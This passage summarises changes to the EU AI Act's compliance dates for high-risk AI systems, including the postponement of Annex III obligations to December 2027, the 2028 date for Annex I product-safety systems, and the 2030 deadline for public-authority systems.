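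According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, moved that date to 2 December 2027. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because of the product safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.
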